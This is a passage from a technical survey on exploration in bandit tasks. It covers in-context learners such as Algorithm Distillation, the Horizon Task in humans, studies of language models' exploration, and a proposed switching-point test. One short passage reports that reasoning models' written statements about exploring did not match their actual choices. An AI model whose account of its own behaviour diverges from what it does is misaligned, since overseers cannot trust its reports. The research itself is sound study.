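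Lee and colleagues prove the equivalence assuming that the model fits its training distribution perfectly. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026), a successor that trains without rewards, relies on the same result. It describes the model as implicitly forming a posterior over tasks, drawing one task from it and following the best policy for that task.

In tests on five-armed bandits with noisy payoffs, the model's regret over 500 steps matched that of UCB and Thompson sampling. It also improved on the agents that generated its data. In one experiment, the data came from a version of Thompson sampling that ignored a linear relationship between the arms. The model learned to use this relationship and did nearly as well as an algorithm that had the relevant features from the start.

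The model therefore doesn't copy its exploration from the recorded plays. Lee and colleagues prove that two data sets lead to the same model if they cover the same histories and whoever chose the plays saw only earlier results. The exploration depends instead on the label, which carries information that no agent in the bandit could have had. Training scores each prediction separately and gives no credit for later reward, so it is myopic by any definition. The agent's choices vary because it is uncertain about the label and samples its actions according to that uncertainty.

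An agent that always takes the most probable label loses this variety. In the two-arm example it would stay with the first arm after a success, as a greedy agent would, but the two rules can differ in other cases. Suppose one arm is known to give a reward of 0.3, and another has a 0.45 chance of always giving 1 and otherwise always gives 0. The agent would choose the known arm because it is more likely to be the best, while a greedy agent would choose the other because it has the higher posterior mean.

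The label doesn't depend on how many rounds remain, so an agent that samples also explores in the last round, as Thompson sampling does.

### When the prediction is a single number

The training loss matters a lot when actions are continuous, as prices are. *OMGPT* (2025), which applies this approach to business decisions, shows that a model trained with squared error learns the average of the possible best actions instead of their probabilities. The model then has no distribution to sample actions from, and it can get stuck.

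Suppose a seller faces one of two equally likely demand curves. At price p, customers buy an average of either 100 − 5p or 40 − p units. The best price is 10 under the first curve and 20 under the second, so the model charges 15. Average demand at that price is 25 units under both curves, so if the noise in demand is also the same, sales provide no evidence about which curve is correct. The model keeps charging 15 forever and earns 375 per round, when the best price would have earned 500 under the first curve or 400 under the second.

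This behaviour is not greedy either. A greedy agent would charge about 11.67, the price with the highest expected revenue, and would soon learn which curve is true, because demand at that price is about 42 units under one curve and 28 under the other. A model that predicts the best action can therefore explore less than a greedy agent.

*OMGPT* reports no such permanent failure in any of its experiments. Its explanation is that a trained network never matches the ideal predictor exactly, and that its errors act as exploration. In the pricing example, an error that raised the price to 16 would separate the two demand curves by 4 units. The paper proves that random errors of a suitable size, which shrinks as the horizon grows, are enough to keep total regret low.

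This resembles pseudo-Thompson sampling but requires less, because the errors only have to vary enough to make the data informative and don't have to follow the posterior. This exploration depends on a network being slightly wrong, so better training could remove it.

### Copying a learner

A model can also explore because it imitates something that explores. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, ran ordinary learning algorithms on many separate tasks and saved everything that happened, from the first clumsy attempts to the final skilled ones. They then trained a transformer to predict each action in these histories from what came before it:

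$$-\sum_t\log P_\theta\big(a_t\mid h_{t-1},o_t\big)$$

Here o_t is what the agent observes at step t and h_{t−1} is the history up to that point. The transformer receives past rewards as part of the history, but it isn't trained to maximise them. The loss is lowest when the transformer acts as the source algorithm would after the same history.

In the two-round game with a known arm at 0.55 and a uniform prior on the other arm, an optimal source algorithm opens with the uncertain arm, so every label for the opening move is "uncertain arm". A transformer that copies it will do the same and give up 0.05 in expected immediate reward.

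Networks trained on other targets with the same bandits make different first choices. A network trained to predict immediate reward outputs 0.55 for the known arm and 0.50 for the uncertain arm, so it takes the known arm. A Decision-Pretrained Transformer gives the uncertain arm a probability of 0.45, because that is how often the arm's true rate is above 0.55. All three networks learn from one step at a time, but they differ in what they predict. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) accordingly analyses Algorithm Distillation and the Decision-Pretrained Transformer as one procedure in which different experts supply the labels.

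To test what happens when the labels contain no exploration, Laskin and colleagues trained an otherwise identical model only on the behaviour of experts that had finished learning. On ten-armed bandits this model did better than random but much worse than the one trained on learning histories, and in most other tasks it failed to explore or improve. Both models had the same loss function, so the exploration must have come from the learning histories.

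In a task where the agent searches a dark room, the transformer also needed a context of two to four episodes to learn a nearly optimal strategy. A shorter context doesn't show whether the source algorithm was still searching or had already found the goal.

Exploration copied from another algorithm can transfer surprisingly well. In the bandit experiment, the transformer learned to copy UCB on tasks where the odd-numbered arms were usually the good ones. When the experimenters reversed this, the transformer still did nearly as well as UCB, while RL² did worse. A plausible reason is that UCB makes no assumption about which arms are good, so the actions the transformer learned to copy didn't depend on one.

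When Laskin and colleagues kept only every tenth episode of a learning history, the transformer learned to improve faster than the algorithm it was imitating. *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025) cautions that learning becomes unstable if the histories are too sparse. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey, calls the distribution of histories the critical design variable and advises developers not to simply discard episodes with low reward. Much of an agent's exploration is in episodes where it tried something and failed.

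A copied strategy also keeps the flaws of its source, so a perfect copy of UCB would still favour rarely tried arms in the last round.

### Three things that look alike

An agent that picks an uncertain option may be valuing information, varying its choices at random, or copying a strategy that explores. The table shows the probability that each rule picks an uncertain arm with a posterior mean of 0.5 over a known arm that pays 0.6.

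| Rule | After one success and one failure | After ten of each | If the agent always takes its top-ranked action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0 | 0 | No change |
| Random choice weighted by predicted reward (τ = 0.05) | 12% | 12% | Never picks it |
| Sampling from a Decision-Pretrained Transformer | 35% | 17% | Never picks it |
| Exact copy of UCB | 100% | 100% | No change |
| Gittins index with γ = 0.9 | 100% | 0 | No change |

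Only the last rule has an uncertainty premium calculated from the future use of what it learns. It picks the uncertain arm only while there is enough left to learn. It doesn't need randomness, so making its choices deterministic doesn't affect it.

If randomness enters when the agent selects an action, always taking the top-ranked action removes it. Pseudo-Thompson sampling would be an exception, because Rentschler and Roberts's agent already takes the action with the highest value and the supposed randomness is in the values themselves. Removing it would require a different method, for example averaging the model's outputs over many irrelevant contexts. The pricing errors in *OMGPT* are similar because they are also present before the agent chooses.

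A policy that copies a deterministic explorer, such as UCB (apart from ties), still explores when it always takes its most likely action. If the source was Thompson sampling, the copy learns a set of probabilities, and always taking the most likely action removes much of the exploration. A copy of an agent that follows the Gittins index would behave just like the agent in the last row of the table, although its training never involved γ or any future reward. An observer could not tell from its behaviour alone whether it calculates the value of information or has learned which choices such a calculation leads to.

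The usual way to train an agent to value information is to credit its actions with later reward. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) did this with a 4-billion-parameter language model. The model had up to three attempts at each task and wrote notes to itself after each failure. Training weighted reward from the next attempt by 0.6 and reward from the attempt after that by 0.36.

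Suppose an agent attempts a task and gets a second attempt only if the first fails. A direct attempt succeeds 40% of the time, and the agent learns nothing from it. An exploratory first attempt succeeds 30% of the time, but if it fails, the second attempt succeeds 90% of the time. If the second attempt has a weight of 0.6, two direct attempts are worth 0.54 and exploring first is worth 0.68. If the weight is zero, the direct attempt is better, at 0.40 against 0.30. Exploring first is better only if the weight is above about 0.26.

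The language model's success rate was higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning by 11 percentage points on the puzzle game Sokoban, 14 on Minesweeper and 19 on a simulated shopping site. Its attempts at Minesweeper were also more varied. But the whole board is visible in Sokoban, so the gain there can't come from uncovering hidden squares. The model may have learned to plan better after a failed attempt, which would raise its score without any premium for uncertainty.

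*MAGE* (2026) compared several ways of assigning credit across attempts. Its preferred method rewards each attempt for the improvement over the one before, R_n − R_{n−1}. If training adds these rewards up without discounting, the intermediate scores cancel, leaving the last attempt's score minus the starting score. The agent is then free to explore in early attempts, as in the method of Stadie and colleagues that ignores reward from exploratory episodes. Agents trained this way reached 91.4% success on household tasks and 100% on the shopping site.

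Training on each attempt's own reward, with no credit passed back from later attempts, produced some improvement but lower final averages. However, a version that passed credit back and used total reward instead of improvement reached 89.8% on the household tasks and barely improved on the shopping site. Crediting later reward gives an agent a reason to value information, but it does not ensure that training finds a policy that acts on that reason.

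## Measuring whether a policy pays for information

A greedy agent can also score well, so a high score doesn't show that an agent gives up reward to learn. A better test is to change the value of information while keeping the options and the agent's estimates fixed. The easiest way to do this is to change the number of choices the agent has left to make.

### The Horizon Task

*Humans Use Directed and Random Exploration to Solve the Explore–Exploit Dilemma* (Wilson, Geana and colleagues, 2014) introduced the Horizon Task, an experiment of this kind for people. A participant plays many short games, each with two new slot machines. Each machine's payoffs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 8 points, around a mean that stays fixed for the game. One machine's mean is 40 or 60 points, and the other's is between 4 and 30 points higher or lower.

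Each game starts with four instructed plays, either two on each machine or one on one machine and three on the other. The participant then makes either one or six free choices, and knows from the start of the game how many. The main analysis uses only the first free choice.

The instructed plays solve a problem with ordinary bandit tasks. People who choose freely mostly play the machine that pays more, so they know least about the machine that looks worse. This means an experimenter can't easily tell whether people avoid that machine because of its payoffs or because they are uncertain about it.

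The choice model gives the probability of choosing machine a over machine b as

$$P(a)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\dfrac{\Delta R+\alpha\,\Delta I+B}{\sigma}\right)}$$

Here ΔR is machine a's average payoff in the instructed plays minus machine b's. ΔI is +1 if a is the less-played machine, −1 if b is, and 0 if the participant has played both equally often. The fitted parameters are the information bonus α, a preference B for one side of the screen, and the decision noise σ.

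Suppose B is zero and the less-played machine has averaged 8 points less than the other. With no bonus and σ = 8, a participant chooses the less-played machine 27% of the time. Doubling the noise raises this to 38%, but no amount of noise raises it above half. A bonus of 8 points raises it to half at any noise level. The bonus therefore shifts the point of indifference, and noise only flattens the choice curve around that point.

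A bonus in the one-choice games can't come from the future use of information. *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* explains that these games serve as a baseline, which controls for how much a person likes or dislikes ambiguity and how much their choices usually vary.

The baseline also corrects for the model's use of average payoffs instead of posterior means. Suppose a greedy participant believes that machine means are normally distributed around 50 with a standard deviation of 16. If both machines have averaged 70, the posterior mean is 66 for the machine with one play and about 68.5 for the machine with three, so the participant prefers the better-known machine. If both have averaged 30, the posterior means are 34 and about 31.5, so the participant prefers the less-known one. These preferences are the same with one choice left as with six, so comparing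 the two conditions removes their effect.

Wilson and colleagues tested 31 Princeton students on 320 games each. With six choices left, the students chose the less-played machine half the time when its average was 8 points lower, which amounts to a bonus of 8 points for that machine. Of the 30 students in the analysis, 25 had a larger bonus with six choices left than with one (p < 0.0001), and 28 had more decision noise. An optimal player would have a smaller bonus than the students and no decision noise.

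In *Random Exploration is Random*, Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026) found both effects again in pooled data from 1,392 participants and 169,376 games. They also asked whether the extra noise is random or only looks random because the choice model is too simple. Neural networks given each participant's identity predicted 81.9% of first free choices in one-choice games but 75.9% in six-choice games. The gap was already present in each participant's first game. Luo and colleagues caution that unmeasured influences, such as where a participant was looking, would also appear as noise.

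### When people get the information anyway

The uncertainty premium predicts a larger bonus when more choices are left, but a simpler habit could produce it too. A person might try unfamiliar things whenever a game is long, without considering whether the choice affects what they learn.

In *Individual differences in strategic exploration may reflect rational consideration of learning*, Nussenbaum and Daw (2024) tested this with 163 adults, who picked apples from two trees and had either one or four free choices. In half of the blocks, participants also saw the apple they would have picked from the other tree. In those blocks, they didn't need to choose the less-known tree to learn about it, so the number of choices left should not have affected which tree they chose.

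Participants chose the less-known tree more often in long games even when the information was free (p = 0.003), and the effect was not significantly smaller than in ordinary blocks (p = 0.072).

Nussenbaum and Daw suggest that people may learn less from outcomes they only watch. On average, the apples that participants had not chosen influenced their later choices about 77% as much as the ones they had chosen. Participants who learned best from the free information also changed their exploration most when it was available. If people know that they learn better by choosing, some premium is still rational. Nussenbaum and Daw also consider that people may take more risks when they have more chances ahead, or may use the length of the game as a cue.

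### Early tests of language models

*Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (Binz and Schulz, 2022) gave GPT-3 a text version of the Horizon Task. With more choices left, the model was not significantly more likely to pick the less-played machine (p = 0.58), and its choices were not significantly noisier (p = 0.14). It tended to pick the machine it had seen more often, perhaps because training to predict text favours repeating a recent phrase.

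GPT-3 showed no sign of valuing information, but it lost less reward than people did, with an average regret of 2.72 points against 3.24.

*CogBench* (2024) later included the task in a set of psychology experiments for language models. It counts choosing the less-played machine as directed exploration. A greedy agent also makes that choice when that machine has the higher average, so the count is informative only when compared with the count from the one-choice games.

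Other researchers used plain bandits. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) write in *When Greedy Wins* that *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024) found short-sighted, greedy behaviour, though GPT-4 did better under certain prompts.

### Newer models disagree with each other

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, compared ordinary models with models that write out their reasoning before answering (o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1). In games with two arms and ten rounds, reasoning raised the models' directed exploration to roughly the level of 45 human players. In a harder task, with four arms whose payoffs drifted over 300 rounds, reasoning again increased directed exploration, but the models used it less effectively than 31 human players did.

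Zhang and colleagues used two-armed games of a single length, so the horizon did not vary separately from experience. An agent in its last round has less reason to explore, but it also has more information about both arms. A bonus fitted to such games shows that a model favours uncertain arms, but not that it does so because it has more choices to make.

*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) describes much less flexible behaviour. When two arms were equally good and sampling allowed little randomness, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 switched after only 3% of losses, and GPT-4.1 after 9%. When one arm was better, the models chose it at least 95% of the time and rarely rechecked the other. With more randomness, Gemini switched more but chose the better arm only 65% of the time.

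In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), a model delegated work to one of two other agents in each of 50 rounds. Across 30 runs, the models usually committed to one agent within the first few rounds and never reconsidered, and in many runs they had picked the worse one.

These results are compatible if reasoning helps models use evidence more than it helps them gather it. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) measured these two abilities separately in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*. Each game had four buttons. One showed red 90% of the time, and the others showed it half the time. A player sampled buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then named the biased one. Guiomar and colleagues compared 46 people with 36 combinations of model and reasoning setting. GPT-5 was among the models.

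Extended reasoning reduced the loss from misreading the evidence by 10.9 percentage points, but reduced the loss from poor sampling by only 3.0. Several models matched or beat people at drawing conclusions, but every model sampled worse than people did, and the difference was significant for all but one model.

The sampling rounds carried no reward, so the test measured whether models can identify which information to collect, not whether they would give up reward to get it. The best strategy was also to keep sampling the button most likely to be biased, which in an ordinary bandit task could look like greedy reward-seeking.

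An experimenter also cannot rely on a model's own account of what it is doing. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) reports that exploration appeared in 92% of reasoning models' written reasoning on laboratory-design tasks. But the strength of the stated intention to explore did not correlate with how rare or novel a model's choices were. The two correlated positively when the models had a tool that estimated uncertainty.

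Prior knowledge also complicates the measurement. Harris and Slivkins (2025), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, found that models are useful for suggesting candidates when there are many options with meaningful descriptions. But a model may suggest an option because it expects that option to do well, which raises the option's posterior mean, not its uncertainty premium. The title of *Semantic Bandits* (2026) attributes a bias in exploration to such prior associations, so a test of the premium needs neutral names for the arms.

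None of these studies measures how much immediate reward GPT-5, or any later flagship model, would give up for information.

### Models trained to play bandits

Chen and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen 2.5 3B and 7B, on five-armed bandits with 50 rounds. They trained some versions with reinforcement learning, using as the reward either the payoffs or a less noisy score based on the chosen arm's true quality. They trained others on worked examples of UCB. The trained models lost about as little reward as UCB and Thompson sampling, and still did well in games six times as long.

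But they were also more likely than the untrained models to give up on the best arm early. Training had improved their average results, largely through more skilful exploitation, while making some bad failures more common.

One version received a reward of 1 when its choice matched UCB's and 0 otherwise. This reward is myopic, but it can still teach exploration, as the overseer's approval can in MONA. Here UCB is the overseer.

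This version often did better than UCB by exploring less. An example from the paper suggests why the reward allows this. After 20 plays, the arm with the highest average has averaged 1.015 over 7 plays. With the bonus Chen and colleagues used, its UCB score is about 1.34, and the next best is about 1.12. UCB therefore makes the greedy choice, and a greedy model gets the same reward as a faithful copy. The greedy model is penalised only on histories where the two rules disagree.

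### A proposed switching-point test

The definitions of the index and the premium suggest a more direct test. What follows is a proposal, and its numbers are predictions.

1. Tell the policy that an uncertain arm pays 1 or 0, that its success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and that the rate will not change during the game.
2. Offer a known arm that pays λ every round, and say how many rounds remain.
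3. Record the opening choice, then start a new game with no memory of the last one.
4. Repeat with values of λ between 0.40 and 0.70, and find the value at which the policy chooses each arm half the time.
5. Do all of this with one round left, then with two and three.

The value found in step 4 is the switching point. The uncertain arm's posterior mean is 0.50, so the premium is the switching point minus 0.50. For a Bayes-optimal agent with a linear payoff, the switching point is 0.50 with one round left, 0.556 with two and 0.591 with three. Other policies would give different patterns:

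| Policy | One round left | Three rounds left | Three rounds left, free information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Greedy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Fixed bonus of 0.09 for uncertain arms | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Same bonus, but only in games with several rounds left | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

Unlike the greedy policy, Thompson sampling switches gradually as λ rises. Its switching point is the posterior median, which here equals the mean. After one failure, the mean is 0.333 but the median is 0.293, so the switching point would be below the mean.

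To separate the switching point λ* from the noise η, the experimenter can fit

$$P(\text{uncertain arm})=\frac{1}{1+\exp\big((\lambda-\lambda^*)/\eta\big)}$$

If η is 0.05, the experimenter can estimate the switching point with a standard error of 0.005 from about 400 choices near it, which is enough to distinguish 0.556 from 0.591. For a clearer signal, the experimenter can use a machine that is equally likely to always pay or never pay. The optimal switching point then rises from 0.50 with one round left to 0.75 with three.

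For a language model, the experimenter should also swap the order of the arms and vary the wording, so that a preference for the first option isn't mistaken for an uncertainty premium.

### Controls for the proposed test

Each of these controls removes one requirement for the premium, and should return the three-round switching point to 0.50:

- **Free information.** Show what the uncertain arm would have paid in every round, whichever arm the policy chose.
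- **A new draw each round.** Replace the uncertain arm's success rate before every round.
- **No memory.** Make every choice in a fresh session with no record of earlier payoffs.

The policy must have information about these conditions before its opening choice. If the experimenter erases its memory without warning, the policy will have made that choice as if it would retain the result.

Nussenbaum and Daw's result is a reason for caution in interpreting the free-information control. If the switching point stays above 0.50, the policy may be following a habit, or it may learn less from payoffs it only observes than from those it receives. The experimenter can check by comparing how strongly later choices respond to observed and received payoffs.

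Another control varies how much evidence the policy starts with. With one success and one failure on record, the posterior mean is still 0.50, but the optimal three-round switching point falls to 0.556. With ten of each, it falls to 0.512. A bonus that ignores the amount of evidence would not shrink this way.

A switching point above 0.50 with one round left needs a different explanation, such as risk-seeking. To test for that, the experimenter can replace the known arm with one that pays 1 with a known probability λ and otherwise pays 0. Both arms then have the same two possible payoffs, so an agent that prefers 1 to 0 should choose the arm with the better odds, whatever its attitude to risk. If the excess disappears, risk-seeking was probably the cause. If it remains, the policy may favor unknown odds for their own sake, or have learned a habit of trying unfamiliar arms.

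### What the proposed test cannot show

The premium is the amount by which the switch point exceeds the agent's own posterior mean, which the experimenter cannot see. Even a greedy policy will switch at 0.59 with one round left if its estimate of the uncertain arm's success rate is wrongly 59%. Asking a language model for its estimate may help, but the model's choices may not be based on the estimate it gives.

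The policy may also not act on the stated number of rounds. Suppose the stated number is one, but the policy acts as if there is a 50% chance of a second round. Its optimal switching point is then 0.533, which could be mistaken for a one-step bonus. Making the information free would bring the switching point back to 0.50, because the excess comes from expecting to use the result later. But many trained policies have no input for the number of rounds left, so the experimenter can only infer what horizon they act on.

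The results apply only to the range the experimenter tested. A policy that switches at 0.50 when rewards lie between 0 and 1 might still give up a lot of expected reward to try an option whose reward could be far larger. A language model may also recognise a textbook bandit and give the textbook answer, then behave differently when the same choice is about which software library to use. Testing several disguised versions of the problem would reduce this risk, but it would not cover situations unlike any of them.
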